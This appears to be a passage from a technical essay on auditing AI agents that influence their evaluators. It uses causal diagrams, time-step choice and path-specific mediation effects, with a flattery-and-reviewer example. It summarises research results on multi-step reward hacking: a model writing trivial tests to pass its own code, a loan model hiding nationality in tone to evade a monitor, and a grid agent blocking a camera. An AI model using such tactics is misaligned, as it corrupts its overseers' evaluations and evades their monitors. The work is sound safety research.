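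The interval also changes which variable a clinician would target for treatment. By a common measure of each variable's overall influence, the best target is physical discomfort in the one-hour data and anxiety in the half-hour data.

Ryan and Hamaker find a similar reversal in real data from one person, who answered questions about mood 1,476 times over 239 days. In their fitted model, self-doubt reduces irritation at very short intervals but increases it after about an hour, mainly because self-doubt makes the person restless, which leads to irritation.

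An effect after half an hour and an effect after an hour are different quantities, so one can be negative and the other positive without contradiction. Treating either as "the" effect is a mistake. For example, a reviewer might notice flattery at once and mark the agent down, then warm to it over the following days. An audit that compared scores after an hour would find that flattery lowers the agent's reward, while an audit after a week would find that flattery raises it. The auditor therefore has to decide when to measure the reward before deciding how finely to divide the time until then. In the example with W, E and G, the reward was always the score after four units, so only the division of time changed.

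Even the direction of an arrow can depend on the time scale. Reisach and colleagues imagine that a person's sleep affects how much caffeine they consume soon afterwards, while the caffeine affects sleep only over a longer period. A model limited to the short period has an arrow from sleep to caffeine, one limited to the long period has an arrow from caffeine to sleep, and both are acyclic. The long-period model also omits the earlier sleep, which becomes an unmeasured common cause of the caffeine and the later sleep.

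### When finer steps miss an influence

Using a finer time step can make a diagram leave out delayed influences if its arrows reach back only a fixed number of steps. In *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) simulated a signal x that affected a second signal y after a delay of about 50 samples. Granger tests, which check whether the past of x improves predictions of y, could not reliably detect the influence when they included fewer than 50 past samples.

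Butler and colleagues also kept the test's look-back at five samples and varied how many samples they discarded. The test worked best when the delay spanned one to five of the remaining samples, which meant keeping roughly every tenth to every fiftieth sample. At the original sampling rate, five samples covered only a tenth of the delay.

Suppose our reviewer takes a week to react to a report. A weekly diagram can show this with an arrow from one step to the next. If we switch to daily steps but still allow arrows only between neighbouring days, the diagram cannot show her reaction. We would need either an arrow that spans seven days or a node that carries her unfinished reaction from one day to the next. Everitt and colleagues' suggestion about fine steps therefore holds only if the analyst adds the variables or arrows that the shorter steps require.

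### Which verdicts survive a finer step

If a subsampled diagram has a path through the evaluator, a path remains when we add the missing time points. By the rule of Hyttinen and colleagues, each arrow in the subsampled diagram stands for a chain of arrows in the finer one, and joining these chains gives a path through the same copy of Z. So if an incentive to influence the evaluator is possible in the subsampled diagram, it is also possible in the finer one. This argument does not apply when variables are averaged over time, because the arrows into and out of an average may involve different moments.

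The absence of a path is less secure, because a finer diagram may reveal an evaluator that changed and recovered between two observations. This is a problem for a safety analysis, since the absence of a path was the only graphical result that could rule out an incentive. To rely on it, we need reason to believe that the evaluator cannot change and recover within one step. The alternative is a graph without time steps. Aalen, Røysland and colleagues (2012) recommend local independence graphs in *Causality, mediation and time*. Arrows in these graphs show how each process affects the immediate changes in another. If such a graph has no path from the agent's action to the evaluator, sampling the process at any interval will not create one.

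The total effect of an action also stays the same when the time step changes, as long as we fix when the action occurs and when we measure the reward. In the W, E and G example it was 1.3608 for every number of steps. The step matters more when researchers have to estimate a total effect from observations, but Sun and Crawford prove that for one class of linear processes, a standard method's estimate approaches the true effect as the observations get closer together in time. Everitt and colleagues' assumption is most plausible for quantities like these.

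The share of reward that came through the evaluator is not stable until the time steps are short compared with the time the evaluator takes to react. In the example, the share only rises as the number of steps increases. It is below 30 per cent at two steps but above 30 per cent at three steps and every larger number, so only the two-step verdict changes when more steps are used. In other cases the share could fall, for instance if finer observations revealed that flattery sometimes irritated the reviewer and lowered the score. Sun and Crawford recommend that researchers check how sensitive their results are to the choice of time points and report this alongside the estimate. An auditor could do the same by calculating the share at several step lengths.

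Changing what counts as one action can reverse a verdict, as the barging example shows. Shorter steps help there only if they separate the move that changes the evaluator from the move that benefits from that change, and if the reward function for the second move uses the evaluator's state at that time.

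## What fixes the right time step?

The timing in an unrolled diagram depends on when the agent makes a decision, when the evaluator changes, and when the analyst draws a new copy of the other variables. The first two are facts about the system that the analyst has to find out, while the third is a choice about how much detail to include.

### What changes with each clock

When we refine the third clock, we describe the same system in more detail. In the example with flattery, leniency and a running score, dividing the four units of time into eight steps instead of four let us follow more of the leniency's influence without changing the reviewer or the score.

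Refining the first clock creates a different problem by giving the agent more decisions. Suppose the agent can praise either a reviewer's judgement or her writing style each day. Only one kind of praise works on her, the agent doesn't know which, and the right kind raises that day's score by 1. An agent that fixes five days of messages on Monday morning gains 2.5 points on average, whatever it chooses. An agent that decides every morning can look at Monday's score and switch if necessary. It gains 0.5 on average on Monday and 1 on each of the other four days, for an average total of 4.5. The second agent gains more from the same reviewer because it can learn how to influence her.

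The time step also changes what the baseline action means. Suppose instead that each day of flattery adds 1 point to the final score by making the reviewer more lenient. If the agent decides once per five-day week, a flattering week earns 5 points more than the baseline of a plain week. If it decides daily, each flattering message earns only 1 point more than a plain one, because the comparison replaces one day's message and leaves the others unchanged. An auditor who flags any action that gains more than 3 points through the evaluator would flag the weekly agent and pass the daily one, though both send the same messages. To treat them equally, the auditor has to define the baseline in days rather than steps, such as a plain message every day for a week.

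The first clock also determines how often the path-specific objective gets a new starting point. An agent that decides daily can exploit leniency that arose by chance the day before, which an agent that committed to its actions on Monday morning cannot do.

### A step length built into training

In the training method of *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), the length of a step affects what the agent learns. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could take into account, so the steps follow the first clock. For each action, the agent receives only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action seems for later steps, not what actually happens next.

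MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high reward from an undesired strategy that requires at least two coordinated steps. The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

In one environment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they cover. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and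 they believe this affected how it learned.

In another environment, a language model rewrites loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects each one after reading only the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone. In one case it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

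The last environment is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that optimised rewards far enough ahead learned to block the camera's view and push in two boxes. The MONA agent, which optimised one step at a time, pushed in one box.

These results depend on where one step ends and the next begins. If the designers had counted writing the tests and writing the code as one step, MONA would have rewarded the model for writing tests that were easy to pass, as ordinary training does. Even with two steps, the model could cheat within the second by writing code that simply outputs the expected answers. The researchers therefore recommend steps that the overseer can evaluate accurately and that are too short, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable harm in one step. They do not know how short that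 would be for an agent far more capable than people.

Designers can also let the agent optimise its rewards over a horizon of the next M steps, with approval covering the rest. Ten one-minute steps and one ten-minute step cover the same period, so choosing M is closely related to choosing the length of a step. In the grid, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. A short horizon also makes it hard to learn good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise. The researchers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder.

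A short horizon gives little protection if the approval depends on later outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers used a frozen model's loan decision as the approval for the rewritten application. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, this time to influence the frozen model.

### Shrinking the analyst's step to zero

The timing of the agent's decisions does not determine how finely we should model what happens between them. One way to avoid choosing a time step is to model that part of the system in continuous time. Ryan and Hamaker describe such a system with a drift matrix, in which each entry gives the effect of one variable's current value on another's rate of change.

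We can derive the matrix for the flattery example from its one-unit coefficients. Each row shows what affects one variable's rate of change.

| Rate of change of | Effect of flattery (W) | Effect of leniency (E) | Effect of score (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery (W) | −0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Leniency (E) | 0.222 | −0.105 | 0 |
| Score (G) | 0.272 | 0.556 | −0.105 |

The entries of −0.105 make each variable fade to 0.9 of its value in one unit of time. If A is the matrix, the total effects after a time t are the entries of the matrix exponential:

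e^(At) = I + At + (At)²/2 + (At)³/6 + …

The term At covers influence along single arrows, (At)²/2 covers paths of two arrows, and so on. After four units, the entry from flattery to the score is 1.3608, the same total effect as before.

To find the effect that avoids the evaluator, we measure every variable as a deviation from its baseline course. Holding the evaluator at baseline then means keeping its deviation at zero, so we can delete its row and column from the matrix. The remaining matrix covers only flattery and the score, and its exponential gives an effect of 0.7128. The other 0.648, or 47.6 per cent of the total effect, passes through leniency. The unrolled diagrams approached this share as their steps became shorter. Ryan and Hamaker get the same kind of result by setting the links on the indirect routes to zero.

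We have to delete the evaluator before taking the exponential, because deleting leniency from the one-unit coefficients would only give 0.8748, the same value as in the four-step diagram.

In continuous time, the share through leniency no longer depends on the step, but it still depends on when we read the score. In this example, the share after a time t is t/(4.4 + t), which is 18.5 per cent after one unit of time and 69.4 per cent after ten. It grows because flattery takes time to affect the score through the reviewer.

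The method also allows feedback, since the matrix can have entries in both directions between the work and the evaluator. In Ryan and Hamaker's example of anxiety and physical discomfort, holding stress and self-consciousness fixed makes discomfort fall further after a sudden increase in anxiety, because those two feelings partly offset the fall. An evaluator can also partly offset an effect. If a reviewer becomes stricter as the agent's scores rise, holding her at baseline will increase the agent's reward. The effect through the evaluator is then negative, so it makes little sense to describe it as a share of the total.

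The matrix exponential works only for linear systems with constant coefficients. If the score is the product of quality and generosity, we have to solve the equations numerically, once with the evaluator responding to the action and once with it following its baseline course.

### Mediation as a flow through time

Aalen and colleagues prefer to think of mediation as a process in time, partly because some mediators cannot be held fixed. Drugs for HIV, for example, work mainly by reducing the amount of virus in the blood. The usual definition of their direct effect requires giving a patient the drugs while keeping the virus at its untreated level. This is hardly possible, and trying would probably change the patient's condition in other ways. For such cases, Aalen and colleagues suggest treating an effect as a flow through a system. The indirect effect is the flow that passes through the mediator,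 and the direct effect is the rest.

Engineers can hold a reward model at its baseline by restoring an earlier copy. No one can restore a reviewer's mood this way, but there is sometimes a substitute, such as removing the compliments from a report before the reviewer reads it. Similarly, Aalen and colleagues mention that blinding patients in a drug trial should make the placebo effect equal in both groups.

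Aalen and colleagues calculate the flows in a linear system by splitting the outcome into two copies, one for each route. In the flattery example, one copy of the score would receive only the direct influence of flattery, and the other only the influence that passes through leniency. After four units, the copies would contain 0.7128 and 0.648. With feedback, we may need more copies. For example, to credit the agent for improvements that came from the reviewer's help, we would have to separate them from the work it did unaided.

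Unlike an unrolled diagram, the graphs that Aalen and colleagues recommend can contain cycles, because each arrow points to the next change in a variable rather than to its current value.

They also warn that an effect may look direct only because we have not measured the steps in between. How often we measure also matters. In a seminar abstract, Aalen (2016) reports that results from a Swiss study of HIV patients depended strongly on the time resolution of the data, and that a coarse resolution may give a very incomplete picture of the mechanism.

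In *Continuous-time mediation analysis for repeatedly measured mediators and outcomes*, Le Bourdonnec, Valeri and Proust-Lima (2025) define path-specific effects for processes in continuous time and estimate them from data collected at irregular visits. In a study of 2,213 older people in France, they found that higher education reduced later difficulty with everyday tasks, mostly through better verbal fluency. The reduction grew with age, so the effect along each path is a curve over age rather than a single number.

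Their software still needs a time step because it approximates the differential equations on a grid whose spacing the user chooses. In simulations with visits about once a year, they first used a step of 0.1 years, then repeated the analysis with 0.05, and they report little bias with either. However, the results they print for the shorter step are identical to those for a different simulation that left out some visits, so these results are weak evidence that the step makes no difference.

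Their method also excludes the loop between agent and evaluator. It assumes that the outcome never affects later values of the mediator, which rules out a score that changes how the agent treats the reviewer. It also assumes that the mediator doesn't affect later values of the other time-varying causes of the outcome. If the evaluator is the mediator and the work is one of those causes, this rules out a reviewer who helps with the next report.

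### When shorter steps stop making sense

Shortening the time step can accidentally change the system. In the earlier loop between work and generosity, the reward after n rounds was 1.75(1 − 0.2^n). If we halve the step and keep the same coefficients, the agent and reviewer complete two rounds a week instead of one, so we have made the reviewer faster. As the step shrinks further, the reward reaches its equilibrium of 1.75 almost immediately. To describe the same reviewer in more detail, we have to change the coefficients so that two half-week steps reproduce one full-week step.

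Such coefficients do not always exist. Suppose a reviewer overcorrects, so that each week her leniency is −0.5 times its value the week before. A half-week coefficient c would have to satisfy c² = −0.5, which no real number does. We would need at least one more variable to describe what happens mid-week. Ryan and Hamaker's method excludes such systems, whose values change sign from one measurement to the next.

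We cannot unroll an instantaneous loop at any step length. Suppose a program chooses a task and its marking scheme together by solving two equations, each depending on the other's answer. Neither choice comes first, so both arrows remain within a single step, however short. Reisach and colleagues quote Pearl's objection that relying on time excludes cases where the order of events is not well defined.

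In other cases a variable has no meaningful value over very short intervals. Ryan and Hamaker raise this doubt about moods, which during sleep might keep changing, stay fixed, cease to exist or reset by morning. They think this matters little for their data because moods carry over so weakly from one day to the next. It can matter more for an agent's work. A half-written program may not run, so an evaluator has no test results to react to. The natural time step is then from one complete version to the next.

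### Evaluators that change at particular events

Many evaluators change only at particular events, such as when a reward model is retrained or a new marking guide is published. The analyst should then set the time steps at those events. Butler and colleagues point out that data recorded at regular intervals are generally not guaranteed to match the timing of the underlying events.

Time steps only have to separate each update to the evaluator from the actions that influenced it and from the scores it changes. Suppose engineers retrain a reward model every Friday night. One week's flattery causes it to add 0.5 points to each flattering report, and the agent submits five such reports the following week, so the effect through the evaluator is 2.5 points. Daily and hourly diagrams both give this figure, because the reward model stays the same between retrainings, and if we set it to its baseline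 on Friday night, it stays there all week. A diagram that treats the two weeks as one step misses the effect.

The agent may also influence when an update happens. If retraining starts after 1,000 ratings, an agent can make it start sooner by submitting more reports. Numbering the updates would hide this influence, so the diagram needs a node for the time of each update. The graphs of Aalen and colleagues can represent the influence directly, because an arrow into a series of events shows an influence on their rate.

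### When a coarse model is good enough

Sometimes an analyst has only a coarse model, or wants one because the detailed model is too large. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define when a coarse and a detailed model can count as models of the same system. Their definition uses the detailed model, a list of permitted interventions on it, and a rule that summarises its variables. The coarse model is an "exact transformation" if, for every permitted intervention, intervening in the detailed model and then summarising gives the same probabilities as making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. Each coarse intervention must correspond to at least one detailed one, and the correspondence must preserve order, so if one detailed intervention extends another, the same holds for their coarse versions.

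Their example of a failure is total cholesterol, which combines two types with opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the disease, because each raises a different type. So the total has no single effect on heart disease. A variable for a reviewer's "goodwill" could fail in the same way if good work and flattery both increased it but affected the score differently.

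*Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* applies this idea to coarsening over time. In its model, X affects later values of Y, and both variables persist over time with random disturbances. Suppose each keeps half its value from one step to the next, and each unit of X adds 1 to the next Y. When we compare X and Y at the same moment, Y is on average 0.67 higher for each extra unit of X. If we instead hold X one unit higher permanently, Y eventually rises by 2. A single coefficient in a coarse model cannot match both numbers, because the comparison uses X at one moment while the intervention changes X at every moment.

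The paper solves this by choosing a summary of X that matches the summary of Y. For Y today, the matching summary weights the latest earlier value of X by 1, the one before by 0.5, the one before that by 0.25, and so on. The resulting equation predicts both what we observe and what happens when we set X to any bounded sequence of values. If X is flattery and Y is leniency, two histories of flattery with the same weighted total have the same effect on leniency today. Ordinary monthly averages of flattery and leniency would generally lack this property. The result covers two variables with influence in one direction, without a mediator or feedback.

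An exact transformation has to agree with the detailed model only about the permitted interventions. This is not enough to preserve path-specific effects, as the one-unit version of the flattery example shows. Suppose the only permitted intervention is to set the initial flattery W. The coarse model keeps W, the leniency E at time 3 and the score G at time 4. In the detailed model, E is 0.486W and G is 1.3608W. The table shows three coarse models that match these values.

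| Equation for the score | Score when W = 1 | Score when W = 1 and E is held at 0 | Share through leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 1.3608W | 1.3608 | 1.3608 | 0% |
| G = 2.8E | 1.3608 | 0 | 100% |
| G = 0.8748W + E | 1.3608 | 0.8748 | 35.7% |

All three equations give exact transformations of the same detailed model, yet they support opposite verdicts. If we also permit the intervention that holds leniency at 0 throughout, an exact transformation must match the detailed model's score of 0.8748 under that intervention when W is 1, and only the last equation does. An exact transformation therefore preserves the effect that does not pass through the evaluator if the permitted interventions include holding the evaluator at its baseline.

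In this example the baseline is 0 for every reviewer. Where it varies between reviewers, setting everyone's leniency to the same constant does not give the natural direct effect. The narrow cut lets leniency respond to the work but not to the flattery, and we cannot reproduce this by setting leniency to any value. To use a coarse model for such a verdict, we would have to calculate the path-specific effect in the detailed model and check that the coarse one gives the same answer.

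## Can the effect through the evaluator be estimated?

So far we have calculated tampering verdicts from equations we wrote ourselves. With a real agent and evaluator, we have to estimate the effects from records or experiments. We can often do this using a diagram with one time step, but such a diagram can misattribute the influence. In the flattery example, a single long step attributed none of the score to the reviewer's leniency, although the share in continuous time was 47.6 per cent. A diagram with several steps attributes the influence more accurately, but we usually cannot estimate its size from experiments alone.

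### From one week to two

Suppose the reviewer reacts to each report in the following week. In week 1, the action then affects the score along only two paths, A_1 → S_1 → R_1 and A_1 → Z_1 → R_1. To find the average score with the evaluator at baseline, we combine the work produced by the new action a with the reviewer's state under the baseline action a*:

Σ P(S_1 = s | a) × P(Z_1 = z | a*) × E[R_1 | s, z]

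The sum runs over all values of s and z. We can estimate the two probabilities by assigning actions at random, and the average score by comparing different combinations of work and generosity.

The first report affects the week 2 score in two ways. The agent builds on it (S_1 → S_2 → R_2), and the reviewer responds to it (S_1 → Z_2 → R_2). The wide cut, which removes all of the action's influence on the evaluator, keeps the path through S_2 and cuts the path through Z_2. S_1 is therefore a recanting witness (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005, *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*), meaning that the action affects it along a kept path, and both a kept path and a cut path lead from it to the outcome.

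Avin and colleagues prove that if a diagram contains a recanting witness, we cannot in general calculate the path-specific effect, even from the results of every possible experiment. We can calculate it if the diagram has no recanting witness and no random term affects more than one variable. Farquhar and colleagues also identify S_1 as the obstacle, although their restatement of the criterion contains a "no" that appears to reverse its meaning.

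The problem can arise even in a single step. If the reviewer reacts to the report before scoring it, as in our earlier three-week diagram, S_1 affects R_1 both directly and through Z_1, so S_1 is already a recanting witness in week 1.

Avin and colleagues apply the criterion to the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. We cannot estimate this effect from experiments, because pneumonia affects survival directly as well as through the antibiotics. We can estimate the corresponding effect for painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

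They also prove that every path-specific effect we can estimate from experiments is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action. This favours the narrow cut, which removes A_1 → Z_1 but lets the reviewer respond to the work. We can estimate the resulting effect by finding out how reviewers respond to the new work when they receive the baseline treatment. However, if the agent's second action depends on the first report and we also cut the arrow from that action to the evaluator, S_1 becomes a recanting witness again.

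### One report with two values

For the wide cut, S_1 depends on two versions of the agent's report. The second week's work must follow from the report the agent wrote under the new action, while the reviewer's generosity must follow from the report the agent would have written under the baseline. In an experiment, we observe only one of these reports for each task.

In an invented example, an agent writes either a cautious first report (the baseline) or a bold one, and half of each kind are strong. A strong first report leads to strong work in week 2 and makes the reviewer generous, while a weak one has the opposite effects. S_1 and S_2 are 1 if the first report and the week 2 work, respectively, are strong, and Z_2 is 1 if the reviewer is generous. Each is 0 otherwise, so S_2 = S_1 and Z_2 = S_1. The score, R_2 = S_2 × Z_2, averages 0.5 for both styles.

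With the evaluator at baseline, a bold report earns a point only on tasks where both styles would have produced a strong report. How often this happens depends on how the two reports would compare on the same task.

| Quality of the two reports on the same task | Average score with the evaluator at baseline | Part of the 0.5 average that depends on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.5 | 0 |
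| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always opposite | 0 | 0.5 |

All three rows predict the same result for every experiment that tries one style per task. Avin and colleagues use a similar pair of models in their proof. Their two models predict the same results for every experiment but give different outcome probabilities when used to calculate the path-specific effect. These probabilities are 0 and 1/6, the same values as here.

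The difficulty arises because the score is the product of S_2 and Z_2. If it were the sum S_2 + Z_2, its average with the evaluator at baseline would be 1 in every row, because the average of a sum does not depend on how its parts vary together. Avin and colleagues note that path-specific effects in linear models can be calculated despite a recanting witness, which is why we could find exact shares in the linear flattery example.

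Even the estimate for week 1 needs an assumption that no experiment can test. The reviewer's state under the baseline must be independent of the score the new action would earn with any given reviewer state. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, call this cross-world independence, because it concerns what would happen to the same case under two incompatible actions. The assumption holds if the random terms for the reviewer's state and the score are independent.

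With a recanting witness, independent random terms are not enough. Adapted to our diagram, Steen and Vansteelandt's formula for the average score becomes:

Σ P(S_1 = s under a and S_1 = s′ under a*) × P(Z_2 = z | s′, a*) × E[R_2 | s, z]

The sum runs over s, s′ and z. Experiments can supply every factor except the joint probability of s and s′.

The same problem can arise in trials of human behaviour. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial in which unemployed people either attended workshops on finding work or received a booklet of tips. Researchers wanted to know how much the workshops reduced depression by helping people find jobs. The workshops may also have made participants more confident, which could improve both their mood and their chances of finding work. Confidence would then be a recanting witness, like our agent's first report.

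### When the evaluator is software

If the evaluator is a reward program or reward model, we can often run both the baseline action and the new action from the same starting state. We save the state of the agent, the evaluator and the task environment, then run the baseline action and save a copy of the evaluator at each step. We then restore the starting state and run the new action, loading the matching baseline copy of the evaluator at each step. The reward from this second run is the wide-cut score. If the system is deterministic, two runs are enough to compute it.

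If the system is random, we also have to decide how chance in one run corresponds to chance in the other. Usually both runs get the same random numbers, but the answer can then depend on how the simulator uses them. Suppose the simulator draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each task and makes both kinds of report strong when u is below 0.5. The two reports then always have the same quality, as in the top row of the table. If it instead makes bold reports strong when u is 0.5 or more, and keeps the same rule for the other kind, the two reports always have opposite quality. Someone who saw only one run per task could not tell the two programs apart.

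Language models choose their words partly at random. Once two reports differ, the same random numbers may select unrelated words, so sharing them does not guarantee that chance affected the agent in the same way in both runs.

Alternatively, we can assume that the two runs are independent. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers can make such an assumption in a simulated environment. The assumption is poor when tasks differ in difficulty, because an easy task may produce a strong report in either style. We can reduce this problem by repeating each task many times with each style, calculating the wide-cut score for that task, and averaging over tasks. If half the tasks are so easy that every report is strong and the rest are so hard that every report is weak, this gives the correct answer of 0.5, while mixing reports from different tasks gives 0.25.

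The procedure requires us to control everything that changes the evaluator. If engineers retrain a reward model on people's ratings, the baseline run needs ratings too. Saving the reward model does not let us return the raters to their earlier state.

### Bounds when the two runs cannot be matched

When we can't justify either choice, we can calculate the smallest and largest effects consistent with the experiments. Suppose that 90 per cent of bold reports and 80 per cent of cautious ones are strong. Bold reports are then weak on 10 per cent of tasks and cautious ones on 20 per cent, so both are strong on at least 70 per cent of tasks. Both can be strong on at most 80 per cent, because cautious reports are strong on only 80 per cent.

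With the score from the previous example, bold reports earn 0.9 on average, but would earn between 0.7 and 0.8 with the evaluator at baseline. Between 0.1 and 0.2 of the reward therefore depends on the evaluator. An auditor who allows up to 0.05 can reject the agent without knowing how the two reports compare on any task, but one who allows up to 0.15 cannot decide. When half the reports of each kind were strong, the bounds were 0 and 0.5, which is too wide to settle most questions.

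Bounds suit either kind of evaluator, but they are most useful for a person, whose earlier state we cannot restore.

### When the evaluator is a person

With a human evaluator, we may be able to divide the action instead of the evaluator. Suppose a new kind of report contains better findings and more compliments. We can send some reviewers the new findings without the compliments, others the compliments with the old findings, and others both or neither. These comparisons give what statisticians call separable effects. Each reviewer receives a report that could exist, so we do not have to combine outcomes from incompatible worlds.

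This works if the compliments can raise the score only by changing the reviewer, and if we can remove them without changing the findings. We may not need to measure the reviewer's mood. Steen and Vansteelandt show that if an action influences the mediator only through one observed variable, and that variable affects the outcome only through the mediator, the variable can replace the mediator in the calculation. Here, the compliments could replace the reviewer's mood, even if an unrecorded cause, such as a bad night's sleep, affected both her mood and her scores.

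Separable effects apply to the narrow cut, under which new findings may still change the reviewer and thereby affect the next score. The wide cut requires S_1 to take two different values, and splitting the action into findings and compliments does not provide them.

Another approach, proposed by Iván Díaz in 2023, replaces the missing value of S_1 with a random substitute called a recanting twin. In our example, some reviewers would read a bold first report and others a cautious one. Both groups would then score second-week work that grew out of a different bold report, chosen at random. The difference between the groups' scores measures the first report's influence through the reviewer, without requiring one report to have two values.

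The calculation with twins measures a different effect from the one we wanted. When 90 per cent of bold reports and 80 per cent of cautious ones are strong, it gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.09, while the original effect lies between 0.1 and 0.2. When half of each kind are strong, it gives zero, although the original effect could be as large as 0.5. A result of zero therefore does not rule out influence through the reviewer. A nonzero result is evidence of that influence, because the calculation always gives zero if the path carries no influence for anyone.

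*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares these substitutes with the original effects. The two agree exactly when the average outcome is linear and the recanting witness and the mediator do not interact, as when the score is a sum. They have the same sign if the influence along a path goes in the same direction for everyone. Flattery that pleases some reviewers and annoys others would violate this condition.

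To see how often the two disagree otherwise, Le and colleagues simulated systems with 320 combinations of parameter values. In four scenarios with a continuous mediator, the ranking of the paths by the twins differed from the ranking by the original effects in 37.5 to 59.7 per cent of combinations. (The abstract gives a maximum of 56 per cent.) For the path through both the recanting witness and the mediator, which corresponds to S_1 → Z_2 → R_2, the twin and original effects had opposite signs in 18.4 to 36.7 per cent. These figures depend on the parameter values the researchers chose, so they do not measure how often the method would mislead an auditor in practice.

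Rankings disagreed more often as the witness's values under the two actions became more negatively correlated, as in the bottom row of our table. No experiment can reveal this correlation. The size of the method's leftover term did not predict the disagreements either, so it was not a useful warning sign. For yes-or-no outcomes, Le and colleagues show how to calculate, from data, limits on the difference between the twin and original effects. An auditor of a human evaluator could report these limits beside the estimate, and should be reluctant to rank paths by their twin effects alone.

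### The reviewer's immediate reaction

Following every path becomes impractical when the agent and reviewer interact hundreds of times. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (Qian, 2025) proposes measuring only the influence that passes through the reaction immediately after each action. One application is HeartSteps, a study in which a phone app decided at random, five times a day for 42 days, whether to suggest physical activity. The mediator was the number of steps a participant took in the next 30 minutes, and the outcome was their long-term activity.

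The calculation changes one suggestion and leaves the app's usual rule in place at all other times. It estimates what the participant's long-term activity would have been if they had received that suggestion but taken the number of steps they would have taken without it. In HeartSteps, the part of the effect that passed through the immediate step count became relatively more important as the study went on.

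We could study a reviewer in a similar way by adding compliments to reports at random and then immediately asking her how much she trusts the agent. Each report must be finished before we randomize, so that the compliments cannot affect the work. We must also assume that, by the time we measure her trust, the compliments have not changed anything else that influences both her trust and the later scores. Qian acknowledges that this assumption is untestable, but it is more plausible when we measure trust soon after the compliment.

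The method counts all other routes as direct, including those through the reviewer's later states. If compliments had no immediate effect but made her more lenient over several weeks, the estimated effect through her immediate reaction would be zero. The method can therefore help us find quick influence on a person, but it cannot measure all the reward that came through her.

### The demand for finer data

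Adding time steps to a diagram also increases the data we need. If we divide a week into five days, we need five records of the reviewer's state instead of one. Suppose we record three yes-or-no facts at each step: whether the agent flattered the reviewer, whether the work was strong, and whether she was generous. Over three weeks, weekly steps allow 2⁹ = 512 histories. Dividing the same period into fifteen daily steps allows 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, so almost all of them would be missing from any dataset.

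We can avoid estimating each history separately by assuming that the same rules apply every day and that only the current state matters. We then need estimates for only eight combinations of current facts. The second assumption fails if the diagram leaves out something the reviewer remembers.

Missing records can also create a false effect through the evaluator. Suppose we record a reviewer's leniency on Wednesday but not her mood on Monday, which affects both that leniency and the score she gives on Friday. Flattery on Tuesday raises her Wednesday leniency but does not affect the score. As in the earlier example of weekly averages, an analyst who did not know about her mood could conclude that flattery raised the score through leniency and lowered it directly by the same amount. Randomly assigning flattery would not prevent this error, because it does not randomise her leniency.

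If Monday's mood were recorded, the analyst could compare reviewers who started the week in the same mood and see that leniency had no effect. Recording the missing state might not be enough if it came after the flattery. If the flattery changed the reviewer's mood on Tuesday evening, and that mood affected both her leniency and her score, the mood would itself be a recanting witness.

For a reward model, engineers can avoid such gaps by saving a copy at every update, and they can set the model's state directly to test how that state affects the score. A person's state is harder to record. Asking a reviewer every hour how generous she feels would supply the missing data, but it might also change how generously she scores.

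## What does unrolling cost in computation?

Fifteen daily steps with three yes-or-no facts at each allowed about 35 trillion histories, but a computer that has the structural functions doesn't need to go through each one. How much work it needs depends on the question. Checking whether an action could affect reward through the evaluator is easy even for a very long diagram. Calculating how much reward comes through the evaluator takes more work, and finding the agent's best policy can be infeasible even when the diagram looks simple.

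### Finding a path and counting paths

To check for a path through the evaluator, we can search the diagram twice. One search follows the arrows forward from the action, the other follows them backward from the rewards, and each marks every node it reaches. Any copy of Z with both marks lies on a path from the action to a reward. Each search uses every arrow at most once, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the diagram. Our weekly diagram has 4 nodes and 5 arrows per week, plus 5 arrows from each week to the next, so a full year has only 208 nodes and 515 arrows.

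*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) uses an equally fast check to find out whether the rule an agent follows at one decision can affect the best rule at another. We could use it to find out whether our agent's best choice in week 1 might depend on how the agent plans to act in week 3.

Listing the paths takes much longer. Suppose S and Z each affect both S and Z at the next step, as in the template from Farquhar and colleagues. An action at time 0 affects S_1 and Z_1, and the final reward depends on S_T and Z_T. If we ignore later decisions, a path passes through either S or Z at each of the T steps, so there are 2^T paths, and all but one pass through the evaluator, Z, at some step. With 20 steps, that is 1,048,575 of 1,048,576 paths. If the agent also observes S and Z before each later action, and the action affects both, a path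 can reach the next step either directly or through the action. The count for 20 steps then rises to 2^39, or about 550 billion.

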